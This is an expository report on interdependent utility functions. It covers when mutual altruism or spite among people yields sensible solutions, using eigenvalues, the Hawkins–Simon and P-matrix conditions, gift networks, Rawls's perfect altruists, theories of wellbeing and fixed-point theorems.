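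The pattern (2, 1, 1) is an eigenvector of this matrix, which means the matrix only multiplies it by a number, called its eigenvalue, here 0.8. The matrix has two more eigenvalues, about −0.54 and −0.26, each with its own eigenvector. Any set of errors is a mixture of the three eigenvectors, and after enough rounds the one that fades most slowly dominates. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, here 0.8. Repeated rounds of care die out when it is below 1, and almost any error grows when it is above 1. For a pair, the eigenvalues are plus and minus the square root of ab, so the spectral radius is below 1 when ab lies between −1 and 1, as before. In a network without loops, every eigenvalue is zero.

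### Three tests for benevolent groups

If no weight is negative, a unique solution that behaves sensibly exists if and only if the spectral radius is below 1. Bourlès and colleagues cite Bergstrom for this result. Two other tests are equivalent and don't use eigenvalues.

David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published one of them in 1949, in a study of industries that use each other's products. Hori points out that linear mutual care has nearly the same form as Wassily Leontief's input–output system. If making a ton of steel used up more than a ton of steel, including the steel needed for the machines and coal, the economy could never deliver any. Likewise, a benevolent group's utility functions have no sensible solution when a unit of one person's gladness returns to that person, through the others, as more than one unit.

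A group passes the Hawkins–Simon test if every principal minor of I − A is positive. Each principal minor is the determinant of the matrix formed by keeping only the rows and columns of one subgroup, which can be the whole group. For two people, the determinant is 1 − aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ. For three, it is 1 minus the product of the weights within each pair and the product around the triangle in each direction. In the example, the pairs give 0.8 for Anna and Ben, 0.94 for Anna and Clara, and 0.76 for Ben and Clara. The whole group gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.112 = 0.388. All are positive, so the group passes.

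A positive determinant for the whole group doesn't rule out perverse solutions. If two couples don't care about each other, and each person puts a weight of 2 on their partner's utility, the determinant for each couple is −3, but for all four people together it is (−3) × (−3) = 9. Both couples still have the perverse solution from the previous section. Hori proves that the Hawkins–Simon condition is necessary and sufficient for a solution in which each person's utility rises with their own consumption and never falls with anyone else's. This definition of a solution is stricter than the one used here because it excludes perverse solutions.

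The remaining test is whether I − A has a dominant diagonal, meaning that in some choice of utility units each person's weights on the others sum to less than 1. In the original units, Anna's weights sum to 1.6. Measuring her utility in units twice as large lowers her weights to 0.5 and 0.3, and raises Ben's weight on her to 0.4 and Clara's to 0.2. Everyone's weights then sum to 0.8. The factor of two comes from the eigenvector, in which Anna's figure was twice the others'.

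### Why the tests agree

Suppose the spectral radius is below 1. Then the series converges, and (I − A)⁻¹ has no negative entries, because every chain is a product of weights that aren't negative. Now give everyone a private payoff of 1, and let hᵢ be the utility that person i ends up with. Each hᵢ is at least 1 and satisfies

hᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ aᵢⱼhⱼ

so it is larger than the weighted sum on the right by exactly 1. Dividing each person's figures by their own hᵢ therefore gives units in which their weights sum to less than 1. This proves that I − A has a dominant diagonal. The converse is quicker. In such units, every round of updating cuts the largest error by at least some fixed proportion, so all errors die out and the spectral radius must be below 1.

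A dominant diagonal also implies the Hawkins–Simon condition. Every subgroup has a dominant diagonal too, since leaving people out only removes weights. If we raise a subgroup's weights gradually from zero to their actual values, the determinant starts at 1 and can become negative only by passing through zero. A zero determinant would mean the weights had an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which the dominant diagonal rules out at every stage, so the determinant stays positive.

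The Hawkins–Simon condition also implies the other tests, which we can show by solving the equations one person at a time, as in the two-person case. After we substitute Anna's equation into the others, Ben's utility depends on itself through Anna, so solving for it means dividing by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After we eliminate Ben as well, Clara's divisor is 0.388/0.8 = 0.485. Each divisor is a ratio of two principal minors, so the Hawkins–Simon condition makes all of them positive. No step then introduces a negative coefficient, so nobody's utility falls when someone's private payoff rises. By the earlier argument, setting every private payoff to 1 then gives units in which the diagonal is dominant.

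### Changing the units

Bergstrom (1999) showed that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices applies to well-behaved systems of mutual care in general. He also extended it to infinitely many people, which is necessary for modeling an endless line of generations, and identified all the transformations that, like a change of units, leave preferences over allocations unchanged.

If each person i's utility figures are multiplied by kᵢ, the weight aᵢⱼ becomes aᵢⱼkᵢ/kⱼ, and these factors cancel when the weights around any loop are multiplied together. For example, the product of Anna's weight on Ben, Ben's on Clara and Clara's on Anna is 0.04 in any units. Eigenvalues and principal minors depend only on such products, so they don't change. The sums of people's weights do change, so the dominant-diagonal test has to allow a free choice of units.

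Adding a constant to someone's utility, or applying any increasing function to it, also leaves everyone's preferences unchanged, provided that the equations of everyone who cares about that person are adjusted to match. Without this adjustment, the preferences change. For example, if Anna's utility figures double while Ben's weight on her utility stays at 0.2, he now cares about her twice as much.

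### When some feelings are negative

In a group with some spite or envy, the three tests are no longer equivalent. Heifetz and colleagues use the condition that I − A is a P-matrix, which means that all its principal minors are positive. This is the Hawkins–Simon condition, except that the weights may have either sign. It guarantees that a linear system has exactly one solution and that a private gain raises the utility of the person who receives it. The second guarantee holds because the person's diagonal entry in (I − A)⁻¹ is the principal minor for everyone else divided by the determinant of I − A, and both are positive.

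A spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee this once weights can be negative. Suppose Anna and Ben put a weight of 1.2 on each other. Anna also puts 1.2 on Clara, who resents her and puts −1.2 on her. Every eigenvalue is zero, and rounds of updating stop after two steps. But if Clara's private payoff rises by 1, Anna's utility rises by 1.2 and Ben's by 1.44, while Clara's own utility falls by 0.44 because she resents Anna's happiness. The solution is stable even though Clara's gain leaves her worse off. The P-matrix test detects the problem, because the minor for Anna and Ben is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44. This is why Heifetz and colleagues, when they discuss the spectral radius as a stronger alternative to their condition, also require it to be below 1 in every subgroup, with everyone else's utility held fixed. Anna and Ben fail that requirement as a pair, and the full group is stable only because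 Clara's resentment offsets their weights on each other.

Any two people who pass the P-matrix test will reach their solution if both revise their feelings in small enough steps, but three people who pass it may not. Suppose Anna resents Ben, Ben resents Clara and Clara resents Anna, each with a weight of −3. All the minors for single people and pairs are 1 and the minor for the group is 28, so they pass comfortably. Anna's utility is (f₁ − 3f₂ + 9f₃)/28, which rises with her own payoff, as it should. But the eigenvalues are −3 and the complex pair 1.5 ± 2.6i. Because the real part of that pair is above 1, errors grow as they circulate around the ring, however small the steps. The test ensures only that at least one person's reassessment doesn't reinforce a disturbance, which isn't enough to stop the disturbance from growing in a ring of strong resentment.

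The dominant-diagonal test avoids both problems if it counts negative weights by their absolute values. Passing it then implies that I − A is a P-matrix and that updating converges. However, many groups with a good solution fail the test, including the pair with weights of 2 and −1.

### Groups with equal weights

Suppose each of n people puts the same positive weight w on everyone else's utility. Let S be the sum of all the utilities and F the sum of all the private payoffs. Each person's equation is

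Uᵢ = fᵢ + w(S − Uᵢ)

Adding up all n equations gives S = F + (n − 1)wS, so S = F/(1 − (n − 1)w). The group is well behaved only if w(n − 1) is below 1. Putting S back into the individual equation and comparing the coefficients gives the reduced-form weight on each other person:

w/(1 − (n − 2)w)

With three people and w = 0.3, this is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Adding up the chains gives the same answer. Anna's concern for Ben is 0.3 directly, plus 0.09 through Clara, plus 0.027 through Ben and Clara and back to Ben, and so on.

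A group may not have a sensible solution even when every pair in it does. Suppose three friends each put a weight of 0.6 on each other's utility. The product of the weights in each pair is 0.36, well below 1, but each friend's weights sum to 1.2. If all three have a private payoff of 1, the only solution gives each of them a utility of −5.

The reduced-form weight reaches 1, which is equal concern for everyone, exactly when w(n − 1) = 1, where there is normally no solution. So people who care equally about each other's utilities can come as close to impartiality as they like but never get there. The weights they need are:

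| People in the group | Upper limit on w | w for a reduced-form weight of 0.5 | w for a reduced-form weight of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 0.1111 | 0.1 | 0.1098 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.00990 | 0.00999 |

In a large group, almost all of the change from slight concern to near-impartiality happens as w rises through the last few percent below the limit. With 101 people and w at 0.009, nine tenths of the limit, each person counts each other person's private payoff at only about 8% of their own. To raise this to 90%, w has to be within about a tenth of a percent of the limit. At that value, if everyone had a private payoff of 1, everyone's utility would be about 901. It seems unlikely that people's concern for each other is set that precisely, so near-impartiality in a large group probably needs some other source, such as a direct concern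 for everyone's private payoffs, which has no such limit.

A person can favor themselves over any one stranger and still care greatly about the group. At w = 0.009, the payoffs of the other 100 people together weigh more than eight times as much as one's own. Anyone in this group would give up one unit of private payoff to bring each of the others a fifth of a unit.

Unequal weights allow some people to be fully impartial, or even to value others' payoffs above their own. In the earlier example of Anna, Ben and Clara, Anna's reduced-form weights are 1.79 on Ben and 1.32 on Clara, so she would rather either of them had a unit of private payoff than have it herself. Her altruistic weight on Clara was only 0.6, but the chains through Ben raise her reduced-form weight above 1. Ben's and Clara's reduced-form weights on Anna are only 0.26 and 0.28. Hori shows that if a matrix satisfies the Hawkins–Simon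 condition, so does its inverse. The reduced-form weights any two people put on each other therefore have a product below 1, so if one weight is 1 or more, the other must be less than 1. A well-behaved benevolent group whose members care about each other only through utilities can thus include one perfectly impartial person, but not two. It also cannot include two people who each value the other's payoff above their own.

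### Gifts in a network

Bourlès and colleagues study people who have different incomes and can give money to those they care about. Their starting equations put one set of weights on other people's private payoffs and another on other people's utilities. They require the largest eigenvalue of the weights on utilities to be below 1, solve the system, and divide each person's resulting weights by that person's weight on their own payoff. Their "altruism network" consists of the resulting weights on other people's private payoffs. They also assume that all of these are below 1, so their analysis excludes Anna, whose weight is 1.79, even though her group meets the eigenvalue condition.

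When people care only about each other's utilities, anyone who cares about Ben takes on some of his care for Clara. Anna's reduced-form weight on Clara is therefore at least her weight on Ben times Ben's weight on Clara. Bourlès and colleagues call a network transitive if direct links are always at least as strong as indirect ones in this sense. Care about private payoffs need not be transitive, since people can care about a friend and be indifferent to the friend's friends.

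Who gives money to whom can depend on whether the weights fall on private payoffs or on utilities. In the chain where Anna cares about Ben and Ben about Clara, both with weights of 0.5, suppose Anna has an income of 175, the other two have nothing, and each person's private payoff is the logarithm of their consumption. Someone with a weight of 0.5 on another person's payoff gives until the other consumes half as much as they do. If the weights fall on private payoffs, Anna gives 75 to Ben, who passes 25 on to Clara, and the three consume 100, 50 and 25. If the weights fall on utilities, Anna has a weight of 0.25 on Clara's payoff and can achieve the same consumption by giving 50 to Ben and 25 to Clara herself.

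Bourlès and colleagues prove that such go-betweens are unnecessary at every distribution of income if and only if the network is transitive. In principle, records of gifts could therefore provide evidence about which kind of care people have. If money regularly passes through go-betweens, and the model allows no other pattern of gifts, the givers can't care only about each other's utilities. Bourlès and colleagues don't test this on data, and they warn that real records would also reflect chance, timing and the cost of making transfers. For example, a relative might pass money on simply because they live nearer.

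However, a transitive network need not come from care about utilities. In their *Supplement to “Altruism in Networks”* (2017), Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet give an example with four people. The second person puts a weight of 0.4 on the third person's private payoff, but the care that reaches the third person through the other two would already exceed that. Care about utilities could produce the 0.4 only if the second person put a direct weight of about −0.07 on the third person's utility, which is mild dislike. Such cases need at least four people, because care about utilities can produce any transitive network of two or three.

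Bourlès and colleagues show that when a government shifts small amounts of income among people whom gifts already connect, directly or through others, gifts generally cancel the shift, as they do for Becker's couple. Gifts don't generally cancel shifts between separate clusters, and separate clusters seem to be normal. In their 1,000 simulations of 20 people, with weights drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75 and incomes between 0 and 1,000, gifts connected everyone only 0.6% of the time.

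Making incomes more equal can therefore make consumption less equal. In one of their examples, three people in a row have incomes of 3, 8 and 0, and each gives to a poorer neighbour until the gap between them is 2. The middle person gives 3 to the last, and the three consume 3, 5 and 3. If the government first takes 3 from the middle person and gives 2 to the first and 1 to the last, incomes become 5, 5 and 1. The middle person then gives away only 1, and consumption becomes 5, 4 and 2, so the poorest person ends up with 2 instead of 3.

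## People who want only one another's good

Everyone in the earlier examples had a private payoff. Suppose that Anna and Ben have none. Neither has any interest in food, comfort or work, and each is better off only when the other is. The interdependent system becomes

U₁ = aU₂

U₂ = bU₁

Putting Ben's equation into Anna's gives U₁ = abU₁, or (1 − ab)U₁ = 0. Unless ab equals 1, both utilities must be zero. With weights of 0.5, Anna and Ben have zero utility whether they win the lottery or lose their house, because neither event appears in the equations. These weights still pass every test in the last two sections. If their utilities start at 16 and 12, updating takes them to 4 and 3 after two rounds and to 1 and 0.75 after four.

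If ab = 1, there are infinitely many solutions. With both weights at 1, the equations require only that Anna and Ben be equally well off, at 5 and 5, say, or at −20 and −20. Updating doesn't narrow these down, since a couple who start at either pair stay there. Cowen (1993) suggests in a footnote to *Altruism and the Argument from Offsetting Transfers* that romantic love may be a "perpetual-happiness machine". A couple who stay at 5 and 5 with nothing else to enjoy would fit that description, but the same weights and circumstances would also keep a couple who start at −20 and −20 there forever.

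The same is true of larger groups. Without private payoffs, the system is U = AU, where A is the weight matrix, and the only solution is zero utility for everyone unless A has an eigenvalue of 1.

### Rawls's perfect altruists

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) describes this problem without equations. He asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would occupy in it. He assumes that the choosers take no interest in one another's interests, and he considers what would happen if they were perfect altruists instead. A perfect altruist wants what an impartial spectator would approve of after sympathising with everyone's pleasures and pains and adding them up.

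Rawls points out that someone who wants only other people's good can get what they want only if someone else has "independent, or first-order, desires". He gives the example of a vote in which everybody votes to do what everybody else wants to do, which settles nothing because there is nothing to decide. He concludes that the choosers can't all be perfect altruists and must have some separate interests, which may conflict.

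The vote resembles the case where ab = 1. Each person wants what the others want if everyone wants burgers, but also if everyone wants Italian food, so the voters fail to decide. If they cared less about one another, everyone's utility would be zero, and they would still fail to decide because they would be indifferent between the two.

### Giving one person a private payoff

If only one person in such a group has a preference of their own, that preference determines what the whole group wants. In the example of the couple choosing dinner, let both weights be 0.5. Anna's private payoffs are still 10 for burgers, 9 for Italian food and 4 for sandwiches, but Ben now has no interest in food. Her utility is f/(1 − ab) and his is bf/(1 − ab), where f is her private payoff.

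| Utilities (Anna, Ben) | Burgers | Italian | Sandwiches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither has a private payoff | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only Anna has one | 13.33, 6.67 | 12, 6 | 5.33, 2.67 |
| Only Anna has one, a hundred times smaller | 0.133, 0.067 | 0.12, 0.06 | 0.053, 0.027 |

Anna and Ben both want burgers, but Ben wants them only because Anna does. Scaling down her payoffs scales down every utility without changing either ranking, so her payoffs can be arbitrarily small. They do have to vary with the outcome, though. If Anna only got a contentment worth 3 from every dinner, her utility would be 4 and Ben's would be 2 wherever they ate, so they still wouldn't care where they went.

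One private payoff is enough in a large group too. In the last section's group of 101 people, each person puts a weight of 0.009 on every other person's utility. If one woman has a private payoff of 1 and nobody else has one, her utility is about 1.08 and everyone else's is about 0.09. All 101 people then want her to get that payoff, although only she has a reason to want it apart from caring about others.

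Rawls says that a problem of justice requires at least two people who want something other than whatever everyone else wants. The algebra gives the same result if nobody is spiteful. When only Anna has a private payoff, she and Ben have nothing else to promote, so they don't conflict. If Ben has his earlier payoffs of 2, 5 and 6 again and both weights fall to 0.1, Anna wants burgers and Ben wants sandwiches. Spite can produce a conflict even when only one person has a private payoff. If Ben had no interest in food and put a weight of −0.5 on Anna's utility, he would want sandwiches because she likes them least.

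However, adding a private payoff doesn't solve the problem of weights that are too strong. Suppose Anna and Ben put a weight of 1 on each other, like Rawls's voters, and Anna acquires a preference for burgers worth 0.01. For burgers, her equation requires her to be 0.01 better off than Ben, and his requires them to be equally well off. The system had infinitely many solutions before she acquired this preference, and now it has none. With weights of 2 there is a solution, but it is perverse, as before.

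So first-order desires are necessary, but they aren't sufficient if each altruist counts all of the others' satisfaction, including the satisfaction they take in other people's. Rawls's perfect altruists can avoid this circularity by counting only first-order satisfactions. They then all rank outcomes by the sum of the private payoffs.

Rawls also calls love and benevolence "second-order notions", since they seek to further a good that is already given. He thinks benevolence is not enough to settle what to do when the goods of several loved people clash. In the model, a mother with a weight of 0.5 on one child's utility and 0.3 on the other's has a definite ranking of outcomes, but only because the model assumes those weights. It doesn't supply a principle for setting them, which is what Rawls thinks benevolence lacks.

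### Whether self-interest comes first

The social theorist Jon Elster has claimed that self-interest is logically prior to altruism. The equations support this in one respect. A world of egoists is possible in a way that a world of pure altruists isn't. If all the weights are zero, each person still has a utility, equal to their private payoff, but if all the private payoffs are zero, nobody has anything to care about.

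This priority doesn't make altruism a disguised form of self-interest. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (2001) rejects the suggestion that people help others only to avoid being distressed by the others' distress. He objects that someone with that aim could often find more efficient means than helping.

The claim that self-interest comes before care for others holds only if "self-interest" means the private payoff. Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior*, defines altruism by the sacrifice of welfare, as opposed to money or goods. His example is a parent who pays $100,000 for a child's college education. If the child's welfare is so bound up with the parent's that paying leaves both better off, Elster calls the motive other-regarding but not altruistic. In that case the parent's whole welfare already includes the child's, so self-interest in this wider sense can't come before care for the child.

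A private payoff, though, need not be selfish. In *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, Moran (2025) distinguishes who has a desire from what the desire is for. Every desire belongs to somebody, but it need not aim at that person's benefit. People try to plant a tree, solve a problem or bring down a local tyrant, and Moran sees no reason to assume that they do all these things to improve their own condition.

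The equations require even less, only that f not depend on anyone's utility. Someone's wish that an old forest survive would qualify, even if that person never expected to see it. So would the wish of the mother in the first section that her son eat vegetables whether or not he likes them, which is paternalistic but not selfish. Defining a private payoff by a person's own situation is therefore narrower than necessary for grounding a system.

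Pure self-love is as empty as pure altruism. Moran takes this argument from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, and sets it beside Rawls's remark. Butler held that happiness consists in satisfying particular appetites and affections, and that without them self-love would have nothing to pursue except the avoidance of pain. Wanting only that your own life go well leaves open what would make it go well, and so does wanting only that someone else's life go well.

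In the same notation, Butler's egoist has the utility function U₁ = cU₁. If c isn't 1, her utility is zero whatever happens, and if c is 1, any value satisfies the equation. Anna and Ben had the same results, so the problem doesn't come from caring about others. An interest in something other than how well anyone's life is going overall has to come first, and "self-interest" seems a poor name for it. Butler's exception for pain also suggests why no actual couple is in Anna and Ben's position. People get toothaches however devoted they are, and a toothache is a negative private payoff.

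### Which theories of wellbeing have the problem

An economist can assume that people have private payoffs, but a philosopher explaining what wellbeing is has to say where those payoffs come from. David Estlund discussed mutual benevolence in this setting in his 1990 article "Mutual Benevolence and the Theory of Happiness", and Cowen credits him with the phrase "benevolence loops". Whether a loop threatens a theory of wellbeing depends on whether the theory defines one person's good partly in terms of another's.

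Philosophers commonly sort theories of wellbeing into three families, which the Happier Lives Institute summarises. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. Desire theorists hold that it is having one's desires met. Objective list theorists hold that it consists of several goods, which may include pleasure and met desires but also things such as knowledge, love and friendship.

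Desire theories are the most vulnerable to this circularity. Suppose Anna's only desire is that Ben's desire be met, and Ben's only desire is that hers be met. We can consistently say that both desires are met or that neither is, and no further fact could settle which. A desire theorist can avoid this by counting only people's desires about themselves, but this has a serious drawback, because a mother's wish for her son's recovery would then add nothing to her own good when it came true.

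A better reply may be that the loop disappears as soon as either of them wants anything else. This works especially well if wellbeing is the share of a person's desires that are met, with stronger desires counting for more. Suppose a wish for tea makes up 1% of Anna's desires by strength, and the other 99% is a desire for Ben's wellbeing, while Ben wants only hers. Let f be 1 if she gets her tea and 0 if she doesn't. Then

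U₁ = 0.01f + 0.99U₂

U₂ = U₁

and the solution is that both utilities equal f. If Anna gets her tea, both lives go as well as they can, and if she doesn't, both go as badly as they can. That is an odd amount to rest on a cup of tea, but it is a definite answer.

In this version, Anna's weight on Ben is the share left over from her other desires, and Ben's weight on Anna is set the same way. If both weights are positive, their product ab reaches 1 only when neither person wants anything except the other's good. The weights can therefore be too strong only when the private payoffs are also missing, and one ordinary desire in either person removes both faults. In the additive model used in the rest of this report, the two faults are independent. This may be part of why Rawls asks only for first-order desires, while economists also worry about how strongly people care.

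Hedonists face a milder problem. If Anna enjoys Ben's enjoyment, her pleasure at any moment depends on the pleasure she saw him take just before. The circle is causal, like the rounds of updating, and there is a fact about how each of them feels at every moment, so a hedonist can say how well off they are. The results are still strange if Anna and Ben have no other source of pleasure. Their shared happiness fades away if the product of their weights is between 0 and 1, and if the product is exactly 1, how they feel depends on how they felt at the start.

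For objective list theorists, the loop is a minor problem. If love is on the list, Anna and Ben each get a private payoff from loving, however the other is doing. The loop returns if the list also includes the flourishing of one's friends, but the other items would still determine how well each person is doing, provided that the friends' flourishing didn't count for too much.

Some theories combine features of these families. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) defends the view that whatever a person takes pleasure in is good for that person, in addition to the pleasure itself. If Anna and Ben each take pleasure in the other's wellbeing, then each one's wellbeing is again defined partly in terms of the other's. But the pleasures also count by themselves, so the theory includes private payoffs. It would need a limit on how much the objects of pleasure add to a person's wellbeing.

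A related difficulty arises for a single person. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, discusses people who value their own lives going badly. Many theories that base wellbeing on a person's attitudes can't reach a determinate judgement about them. If a man's only desire is that his life go badly, then a bad life gives him what he wants and so goes well, while a good life doesn't and so goes badly. This is nearly the reverse of Anna and Ben's case, because neither answer is consistent for him and both are for them. Davies argues that theories based on what people value for their own good escape this paradox, but proposes another that also affects these theories.

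## Care whose strength varies with the other's utility

In every system so far, an extra unit of Ben's utility has been worth the same to Anna whether he was miserable or content. Hori points out an unrealistic consequence of this. However little a person has to live on, their utility can be as high as you like if somebody they care about is well enough off. It seems more plausible that the effect levels off, as in this pair of equations:

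U₁ = √U₂

U₂ = √U₁

Neither person has a private payoff here, and utilities can't fall below zero. Anna's weight on Ben is the slope of the square root function at his current utility U₂, or 1/(2√U₂). The weight is 1 when U₂ is 0.25, 0.5 when U₂ is 1, and 0.25 when U₂ is 4, so an extra unit for Ben matters more to Anna the worse off he is.

### Happy or unhappy together

This is the couple from the first section who can both be happy, at 1, or both unhappy, at 0. Ray and Vohra credit the example to Jorge Vásquez and Marek Weretka. *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games* (Vásquez and Weretka, 2020) bases its model on affective empathy, the psychologists' term for the automatic spread of emotions from one person to another. Cognitive empathy, by contrast, works through what people believe about each other's thoughts and intentions. If Anna catches Ben's mood and he catches hers, their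 circumstances may not determine how either of them feels.

In this example, though, the unhappy solution is very fragile, because a couple stays at zero only if both start there. If both start at 0.01, updating takes them to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, 0.75 and 0.87, and on towards 1. If both start at 16, they fall to 4, 2, 1.41 and 1.19, also approaching 1.

The second, unhappy solution also depends on utility having a floor. If we measure utility by its logarithm, which changes nobody's preferences, the equations become linear, with both weights equal to 0.5. Their only solution corresponds to the happy one, since the logarithm sends the unhappy one to minus infinity.

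### Adding private payoffs

Suppose Anna and Ben both have a private payoff of x:

U₁ = x + √U₂

U₂ = x + √U₁

Their utilities must be equal. If Anna's were higher, Ben would gain more from hers than she gained from his, which would make his the higher one. So both equal some U with U = x + √U. Writing s for √U turns this into s² − s − x = 0, and therefore

s = (1 ± √(1 + 4x))/2

Only values of s that aren't negative count, because s is a square root.

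| Private payoff of each | Utility of each | Slope at that utility | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.37 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | Infinite | No |
| −0.1 | 0.79 | 0.56 | Yes |
| −0.1 | 0.013 | 4.44 | No |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | From above only |
| −0.3 | No solution | | |

Stability depends on the slope because, close to a solution, each round of updating multiplies a small shared error by roughly the slope. With payoffs of −0.1, a couple who start at 0.02 move away from the lower solution, to 0.04, 0.10 and 0.22, and settle at 0.79. A couple who start at 0.01 fall to 0 and then to −0.1, where the square root is no longer defined. For larger groups, Heifetz and colleagues use the spectral radius of the table of slopes at the solution. This test applies only to small disturbances, since a large one may move people to a different solution.

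The lower solution also responds perversely to payoffs. If both payoffs improve from −0.1 to −0.05, it falls from 0.013 to 0.003, while the upper solution rises from 0.79 to 0.90. Near the lower solution, Anna and Ben behave like a couple with constant weights of 4.44.

With payoffs of −0.3 there is no solution, because √U exceeds U by at most 0.25, so each person's pleasure in the other can make up for a private loss of at most 0.25. A solution does exist if a partner whose utility is below zero contributes nothing, and both people then have a utility of −0.3. The same change gives the couple with payoffs of −0.1 a third solution, at −0.1, which is stable.

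### Bounded care

A round of updating is a function that turns one list of utilities into another. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged, so the solutions of an interdependent system are the fixed points of its updating function. Mathematicians have proved several general theorems about when fixed points exist, and economists have applied three kinds to this problem.

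One kind needs bounds. A commenter under *taking into account another's preferences* suggested limiting the utility that a person can get from others, because ab < 1 is "a tricky constraint". We can try this on the earlier couple with weights of 2 and private payoffs of 10 and 4. Suppose Anna's utility still changes by twice Ben's, but his effect on her can never exceed 30 in either direction, and the same holds for her effect on him. The couple then has three solutions:

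| | Anna | Ben | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | 40 | 34 | Yes |
| Middle | −6 | −8 | No |
| Lowest | −20 | −26 | Yes |

The middle solution is the perverse one from before, but a couple who start near it no longer rise or fall forever. They stop at 40 and 34 or at −20 and −26. If they start from their private payoffs, they reach the highest solution in two rounds. Unlike the solution at zero in the square-root example, the lowest solution here survives any small disturbance, so this is a better model of two people who could be stuck in either mood. (A hard limit has an odd side effect. At both stable solutions the limit is binding, so neither person cares about small changes in the other's utility. A smooth curve would leave some care there.)

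If nobody's utility ever falls when someone else's rises, and each person's utility stays between a lowest and a highest possible value, Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees a lowest and a highest solution, even when the functions jump. When they don't jump, the lowest solution can be found by starting everyone at their lowest value and repeatedly recalculating everyone's utility from the current values. The first round can't lower anyone's utility, so no later round can either. Because the utilities never fall and can't pass a ceiling, they approach a limit, which is the lowest solution. Starting everyone at their highest value leads down to the highest solution in the same way.

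Shinotsuka (2001), in *Interdependent Utility Functions in an Intergenerational Context*, applies the theorem to people who care about one another's utilities, and obtains utility functions in which each person's utility rises with their own consumption and never falls with anyone else's. People can care about others arbitrarily strongly, as long as the effect on their own utility is bounded for any given level of their own consumption. Shinotsuka shows that the bound matters with the linear pair whose weights have a product above 1, where the only solution is perverse. The theorem does not guarantee a unique solution, and the capped couple has two with effects of the right sign.

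If some feelings are negative, Tarski's theorem no longer applies, but bounded functions still have a fixed point if they are continuous, by a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer. Without continuity, there may be no solution. For example, if Ben's utility always equals Anna's, and hers is −1 when his is zero or more and 1 when his is below zero, no pair of utilities fits. Continuous hatred can also produce several solutions, as Ray and Vohra mention, but in these one person has high utility and the other low. If Anna and Ben have weights of −2 with the same limit of 30, the stable solutions are 40 for her and −26 for him, or −20 for her and 34 for him.

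### Contractions

Limits on the strength of care can guarantee a single solution. For the square-root couple with private payoffs of 0.5, both utilities are at least 0.5 after one round, and the slope of the square root is at most 0.71 from that point upwards. So if two lists of utilities differ by at most 1 for each person, they differ by at most 0.71 after the next round, at most 0.5 after the one after that, and so on.

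A function is a contraction if it shrinks the distance between any two points by at least some fixed proportion. Each round's change in utilities is then smaller than the last by at least that proportion, so the utilities converge to a fixed point wherever they start. From 100 each, this couple's utilities go to 10.5, 3.74, 2.43, 2.06 and 1.94, towards 1.87. There can't be a second fixed point, because a round would leave both points where they were, and a contraction has to bring them closer together.

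Shinotsuka's second theorem uses this argument. If the functions are continuous and satisfy a further bound, and one round is a contraction, there is exactly one set of utility functions. The contraction argument itself works for hatred as well as love if the slopes are small enough in absolute value. Heifetz and colleagues point out that several rounds together can be a contraction even when a single round isn't. For example, with constant weights of 4 and 0.2, one round can quadruple an error, but two rounds always multiply it by 0.8.

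A system can have a single solution without being a contraction. If the square-root couple each have private payoffs of 0.1, the slope reaches 1.58 at the bottom of the range, so updating isn't a contraction there. They still have only one solution, at 1.19.

### Slopes below one

A contraction requires the slopes to stay below some fixed limit that is less than 1. If the slopes are less than 1 everywhere but have no such limit, there is at most one solution, and there may be none.

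If Anna's utility starts at u, Ben's utility responds to it, and hers then responds to his, giving a new value φ(u). A solution is a point where φ(u) = u. The slope of φ is the product of the slopes of Anna's and Ben's responses. If that product is always below 1, φ(u) − u falls as u rises, so it can be zero at most once. But it may never reach zero, because it can level off while still positive.

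Heifetz and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for groups of any size, namely that I minus the table of slopes is a P-matrix at every point. A theorem that David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido published in 1965 then rules out a second solution. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Heifetz and colleagues add an example of two altruists who have no solution. When both private payoffs are zero and the other person's utility v is zero or more, each person's utility is

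v + e⁻ᵛ

This is always more than v. It is 1 when v is 0, 1.37 when v is 1, and 5.007 when v is 5. A similar formula for negative v also gives more than v. Each person would therefore have to be happier than the other, which is impossible. Yet the slope, 1 − e⁻ᵛ, is always below 1, and the couple passes the dominant-diagonal, spectral-radius, and P-matrix tests at every point.

If both start at zero, their utilities rise to 1, 1.37, 1.62 and 1.82 in the first four rounds. They reach about 6.9 after a thousand rounds and 13.8 after a million, and never stop rising. A small private loss restores a solution. With payoffs of −0.01, both utilities settle at 4.6.

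The slopes in this example get arbitrarily close to 1 as utilities rise. In a linear system the slopes are the same everywhere, so any gap between them and the limit stays constant, which is why the same tests guaranteed a solution for groups with constant weights.

### Rewriting the system as utilities over allocations

The reduced form of a linear system is a table of numbers. A nonlinear system may have a reduced form too, but it is a set of functions that assign utilities to each allocation, meaning each list of what everybody consumes. For the square-root couple with equal positive payoffs, it is

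U = x + 0.5 + √(x + 0.25)

The reduced-form weights now depend on how well off people are. When both private payoffs are 0.5, Anna gives a small change in Ben's payoff 0.37 times the weight she gives an equal change in her own. When both payoffs are 6, both utilities are 9, and she gives it only 0.17 times the weight.

Hori (2001), in *Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence*, gives conditions for such functions to exist and describes exactly which functions they can be. His condition for existence is that the slopes never exceed some table of constant weights that passes the Hawkins–Simon test. The system then has exactly one solution for every allocation. For example, if Anna's slope never exceeds 1.1 and Ben's never exceeds 0.9, the constants pass because their product, 0.99, is less than 1. For the two altruists without a solution, the smallest possible constants are 1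 and 1, which fail.

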